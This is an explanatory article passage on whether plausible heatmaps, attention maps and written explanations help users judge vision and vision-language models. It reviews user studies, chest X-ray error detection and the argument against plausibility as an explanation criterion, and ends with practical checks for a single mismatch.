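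### Plausible or not, faithful or not

Suppose people would mark the racket in the tennis photo, and the model answers "tennis". The conclusion a user is likely to draw depends on how plausible the heatmap is, but whether that conclusion is sound also depends on how faithful the heatmap is.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The heatmap highlights the racket, and the model uses it. The user accepts the answer, usually with good reason. | The heatmap highlights the racket, but the model answers from the words "What sport". The user accepts the answer and thinks the model recognised the racket. |
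| **Implausible** | The heatmap highlights the court lines, and the model uses them. The user rejects a sound answer or finds a real fault. | The heatmap highlights the sky, but the model uses the racket. The user rejects a sound answer or looks for a fault that doesn't exist. |

The plausible but unfaithful heatmap is probably the most dangerous, because nothing about it prompts the user to check. It may do no harm with this photo, where "tennis" is correct, but the user may then believe the same model when it answers "tennis" for a volleyball match. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

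A faithful heatmap that looks implausible can help users judge a model or mislead them. If the model recognises the particular markings of a tennis court, the lines are good evidence, and a user who rejects the answer because the heatmap highlights them makes a mistake. But if the model answers "tennis" for any white lines on a green surface, the user has found a real fault. The heatmap could look the same in both cases. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, cite two studies that suggest explanations that conflict with users' expectations may lower both their stated trust in a model and how often they follow it.

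A plausible and faithful heatmap doesn't guarantee a right answer either, because a model can use the right region and still misinterpret it.

### Predicting whether a model will answer correctly

In the usual experiment on visual question answering, participants see a photo, a question and sometimes an explanation, and guess whether the model will answer correctly. Explanations can improve these guesses only if they tend to look different when the model is wrong.

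In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) ran this test with 280 online workers. They used the hierarchical co-attention model whose attention maps Das and colleagues had compared with human ones. Each worker saw 50 practice photos and 50 test photos, all with the same question, such as "What time is it?". Some workers guessed whether the model would be right and others guessed its exact answer. The explanations were attention maps over the photo and the question's words, Grad-CAM heatmaps, or the model's confidence in its top five answers.

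None of these explanations made a statistically significant difference. Telling workers after each practice photo what the model had done did help, raising their accuracy at predicting success or failure from 62.7% to about 76% and their accuracy at predicting the exact answer from 21.3% to 51.1%. The study covered only seven questions, so it could have missed a small benefit from the explanations.

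The heatmaps may have contained information that people couldn't use. A small neural network that received the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for one that received the question and general image features. A network that received the model's probabilities for all 1,000 possible answers reached 81%.

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, found a likely reason why attention maps don't help. Participants expected the model to be right more often when its attention map agreed with the human attention map from VQA-HAT for the same question. But the average rank correlation between the two maps was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so agreement was almost useless for predicting whether the model was right.

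Ray and colleagues therefore added error maps. They trained a second network to predict whether the model would fail, then used Grad-CAM to show which regions led to a prediction of failure. In the table, "selected attention" comes from the attention head whose agreement with people differed most between right and wrong answers. "Human-trained attention" comes from a network trained to predict people's maps.

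| What participants saw | Expected a right answer when the model was right | Expected a right answer when the model was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64% | 51% | 13 points |
| Ordinary attention map | 63% | 50% | 13 points |
| Selected attention and error map | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Human-trained attention and error map | 65% | 45% | 20 points |

With error maps, participants were better at telling the two situations apart, but their overall accuracy rose only from about 57% to 60%. The 30% improvement the paper reports is not in percentage points. The second network predicted failures with about 70% accuracy, so participants might have done better if they had simply seen its prediction.

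The human-trained maps agreed much better with VQA-HAT, with a correlation of 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones. Ray and colleagues conclude that training attention to be human-like makes it look relevant even when the model fails. Participants who saw these maps were no better overall at predicting whether the model would succeed than those who saw the less human-like ones.

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) reported a more favourable result, with 90 participants and 10,513 trials. Explanations significantly improved participants' predictions when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). These p-values may overstate the certainty, because each group had only 15 people and one person's answers across many trials are not independent. Some explanations also included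 object labels and descriptions that people had written for the photos, but these can't account for the whole benefit, because the group that saw only attention maps also improved.

Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was before they made their prediction. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the model was right, but with less accurate ones when it was wrong. One group, which could redraw the attention map and see how the answer changed, was more confident in its initial predictions than the other explanation groups but less accurate on average.

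Park and colleagues also found that people were better at guessing whether a model had answered correctly when they saw its explanations. The participants saw the correct answer to each question but not the model's answer, so they could check whether the explanation fitted the correct answer. A user who doesn't know the correct answer can't do this.

### How people judge heatmaps of objects

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods in 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a photo and a heatmap for an image classifier's prediction, but not the predicted label, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. For everyday objects, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

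Kim and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, a tendency to believe a prediction because it comes with an explanation. The study had no group without explanations, because participants would have had nothing to judge. It therefore shows that people believed many wrong predictions, but not that the heatmaps caused them to.

In a harder task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible bird species and chose the one they thought was correct. They were right 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When asked instead which species the model had chosen, they answered correctly in 53.6% of the cases where the model was wrong. The heatmaps thus helped participants identify the model's choice more than judge whether it was right.

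Participants' confidence had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap located the object. This seems to conflict with the finding that people trust attention maps that highlight relevant regions, but the tasks were different. People can tell from a question such as "What kind of truck is this?" where the evidence should be. With a bird image and no species name, they can't know whether the wing or the beak should matter, and most of the heatmaps may have fallen somewhere on the bird.

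Participants valued explanations even though the heatmaps were of limited use. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk settings and 10.9% in high-risk ones.

Mohseni and colleagues asked 200 people to rate how well Grad-CAM heatmaps explained a classifier's recognition of cats and dogs. For each photo, ten other people had marked the areas most representative of the animal. The ratings correlated more strongly with how closely the heatmap matched these marks (0.43) than with how closely it matched the animal's full outline (0.27), probably because people cared more about some parts of the animal, such as the face, than others.

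Raters were also harsher on heatmaps that missed part of the animal than on heatmaps that marked the background. This could make shortcuts harder to find. If a model recognises fire hydrants partly from the street, a faithful heatmap will mark the street as well as the hydrant, and raters may overlook the mark on the street. Mohseni and colleagues did not ask whether people trusted the classifier, so their results concern only the perceived quality of the heatmaps.

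### Written explanations and word highlights

Few studies examine how users come to trust current vision-language models, as *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes. A study by He and colleagues tested the explanations that these models write. Participants saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the photo, and judged whether the answer was correct. A blind user would be in the same situation, although the participants were not selected for being blind.

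The researchers gave each explanation two scores. For visual fidelity, GPT-4o turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the photo and then answered them by inspecting it. The score is the share of claims it confirmed. Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation $E$ supports the model's answer $a_0$ more than the other options $a_j$:

$$S = \frac{P(E \text{ supports } a_0)}{\sum_j P(E \text{ supports } a_j)}$$

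In one example, a model wrongly answered that a photo showed noon, and cited a clock and the shadows as evidence. Only half of its claims about the photo were accurate. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but it also supported "afternoon" with 0.72, and "morning" with only 0.01. Its contrastiveness was therefore 0.98/1.71, or 0.57. Multiplying this by the accuracy score of 0.5 gives about 0.29.

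Each condition had 30 participants and 300 judgments per dataset. On one set of multiple-choice questions, showing the product of the two scores raised participants' accuracy, excluding "unsure" responses, by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone. Over-reliance fell by 15.4 points and under-reliance by 5.3. Random scores did not produce this benefit, and relabelling the real score as general "AI confidence" made little difference, so participants apparently benefited from the score's relationship to correctness rather than its name.

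These scores help users judge an answer, but they don't show how the model reached it.

Word highlights can also hide how a model reached its answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) examines text models with two parts, one that selects words and one that makes a prediction from them. Researchers usually call the selected words a faithful explanation because the second part receives nothing else. In an invented film review, the word "Iran" causes the first part to classify the review as negative. It then passes on only the word "disappointed", because its training rewarded choosing words that people would choose. A user would see a reasonable highlight and not know that replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction.

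The positions of the highlights can also reveal the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict three such models' decisions on film reviews using only the positions of the selected words, not the words themselves. For one model, the classifier was correct 62.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The second part of that model could therefore have used the pattern of positions, though the result doesn't prove that it did. Jacovi and Goldberg didn't test how users respond to such highlights.

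### Heatmaps and radiologists' marks

A doctor might use an odd heatmap as a warning that a model's diagnosis is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps can be used this way. They trained two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital and from others in the US and Vietnam.

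Radiologists had outlined 520 findings at the second American hospital. The highest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the outline for 57.5% of these findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, their point fell inside the outline for 88.8%.

To see whether heatmaps could identify individual errors, the researchers measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. This measure doesn't require a radiologist's outline, which a hospital wouldn't have before someone had read the X-ray. They compared it with the decision margin, a measure of confidence based on how far the classifier's score was above its threshold for reporting a disease. The table shows the results for the convolutional network. Each figure is the probability that a correct report scores higher than a false alarm, so 0.5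 is chance.

| X-rays | Heatmap's concentration on the chest | Decision margin |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Second American hospital | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Vietnamese hospitals | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heatmap helped detect errors only in Vietnam, where it still did worse than the margin. At the training hospital, after the researchers accounted for confidence, false alarms were slightly more likely when the heatmap concentrated more on the chest. In Vietnam the relationship was the opposite. An error detector that learned from the training hospital's data to combine confidence with the heatmap measure therefore performed worse in Vietnam than one that used confidence alone.

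Keeping only the half of reports with the largest margins lowered the share of false alarms in Vietnam from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps instead lowered it to 50.3%. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor confidence rather than heatmaps.

However, concentration on the chest is a loose measure of plausibility, because a heatmap on the wrong lung would score well even though a radiologist would immediately object to it. Also, no doctors used the heatmaps in the study, and the classifiers it tested don't process text.

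In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% of 33 physicians agreed that it was important for an AI system to explain its diagnosis, and they preferred a box around the finding together with a written report. Across all types of explanation, 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses. That figure doesn't show how many would have trusted them without an explanation.

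When a heatmap misses a tumour, the heatmap may misrepresent what the classifier used, or the classifier may have used something other than the tumour. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) separately tests, in mammography, whether the heatmap locates the tumour, whether it marks the pixels that the classifier uses, and whether the classifier relies on the tumour.

### Whether explanations should aim to be plausible

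*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that researchers should not choose or train explanation methods for their plausibility. Of 181 papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed an explanation method and tested it quantitatively, 68 used plausibility as a criterion. More recently, Gong and colleagues gave building trust as one reason to reward heatmaps that fall inside human-drawn boxes.

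The central argument is that plausible explanations encourage users to accept answers without helping them tell right from wrong. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy and $H$ the user's accuracy without help. The user accepts a share $t$ of the model's right answers and a share $u$ of its wrong ones. If the user decides independently after rejecting an answer, the accuracy of the two together is

$$T = At + H\big[A(1-t) + (1-A)(1-u)\big]$$

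If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, then $t = u$, and the formula simplifies to $T = tA + (1-t)H$. This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so the user and the model together can't do better than the more accurate of the two. The table assumes the model is 80% accurate and the user 70%. The last row uses the rates at which participants in HIVE believed predictions about birds.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy together |
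|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 78.0% |
| 95% | 95% | 79.5% |
| 95% | 50% | 85.8% |
| 72.4% | 67.2% | 78.0% |

If every heatmap becomes more convincing, the user moves from the first row to the second, which helps only because the user now defers to a more accurate model. The user reaches the third row only if the heatmaps are less convincing when the model is wrong. Questions that are hard for the model are often hard for the user too, so the benefit would probably be smaller in practice.

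The paper supports its assumption about users with data from 35 neurosurgeons, who each graded 25 brain tumours with help from a model and its heatmaps. They rated the heatmaps' plausibility at 6.45 out of 10 on average when their final decision agreed with the model's, and 3.82 when it did not. This fits the idea that plausible heatmaps persuade people, but surgeons may also have rated a heatmap higher because they already agreed with the model.

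In another test, the paper compared 16 heatmap methods on brain scans. Methods with more plausible heatmaps on average also produced more misleading ones, which the paper defines as plausible heatmaps for wrong predictions. This follows almost automatically from the definition, since the predictions were the same for every method, but it is still a real drawback of choosing a method by plausibility.

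The paper also argues that an explanation can be understandable without being plausible. Suppose a model identifies a bee from the flower next to it. A heatmap highlighting the flower, with a caption naming it as the evidence, shows the user what is wrong with the model's reasoning, even though nobody would consider the flower a good reason for identifying the bee.

The case for using plausibility is strongest for comparing whole models. Bang and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits in images with a coloured square in the corner. During training, the colour always matched the digit for the first model and was random for the second. Both models were at least 98% accurate on test images where the colours matched the digits, but the highest-scoring point in the heatmap was on the digit in only 4.8% of images for the first model, compared with 69.9% for the second. On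 test images with random colours, the first model's accuracy fell to 46.1%. Comparing the heatmaps with the digits exposed this fault without anyone having to suspect the square first.

This is consistent with the X-ray results. A model that relies on a shortcut will produce odd heatmaps for many images, including those it gets right, so the pattern across images can reveal the shortcut even if a single heatmap is weak evidence about a single answer. This check works only if nobody has tuned the heatmaps to look plausible, because that tuning could hide the shortcut.

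*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* accepts a limited role for plausibility and recommends measuring whether it correlates with something users need to know, such as whether the answer is right or the model is biased. For the 16 methods on brain tumours, the correlation between plausibility and the quality of the model's decision was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The paper also accepts that training a model to produce plausible explanations may help it learn better features, although this improves the model and not the explanation method.

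A map can be useful without being faithful, like the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined in 2020. Ray and colleagues describe an artificial map that has a spot in the centre when their second network predicts a right answer and is random otherwise. This map scored far higher than any real map on their measure of helpfulness, but a plain confidence score would help users just as much without appearing to show the model's evidence.

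### Checking a single mismatch

Suppose a model answers "tennis" and the heatmap highlights the court lines, but a user would have marked the racket. The user can investigate with the following checks, ordered from least to most work.

1. Answer the question from the photo while ignoring the heatmap. This shows whether the model's answer is right, which the heatmap can't establish. Then consider whether the court lines could also be good evidence.

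2. Find out what the heatmap shows. It may explain the whole response instead of the word "tennis", or it may show raw attention. If the software has stretched the colours, the difference between the lines and the racket may be tiny.

3. Ask the same question with a blank image and with a photo of another sport. If the answer is still "tennis", the model is probably answering from the question, and the choice between the racket and the lines hardly matters.

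4. Replace the court lines with plain court, then restore them and replace the racket, and finally replace both. Do the same with an unimportant region of similar size. With a generative model, compare the probability of "tennis" each time, or repeat the question several times if the probabilities aren't available. If only the lines matter, the heatmap was right about the model. If only the racket matters, the heatmap was wrong. If the answer changes only when both are missing, either one was enough, and the user and the heatmap simply picked different evidence.

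5. If replacing the lines has no effect, try a second attribution method that measures something different. With access to the model's internals, also test whether the tokens at those positions matter for reasons unrelated to the visible lines.

6. If the lines do matter, try photos in which they would lead to the wrong answer, such as a badminton court with similar markings. A model that still answers "tennis" has a fault that will affect other photos, even though its answer to this one was correct.
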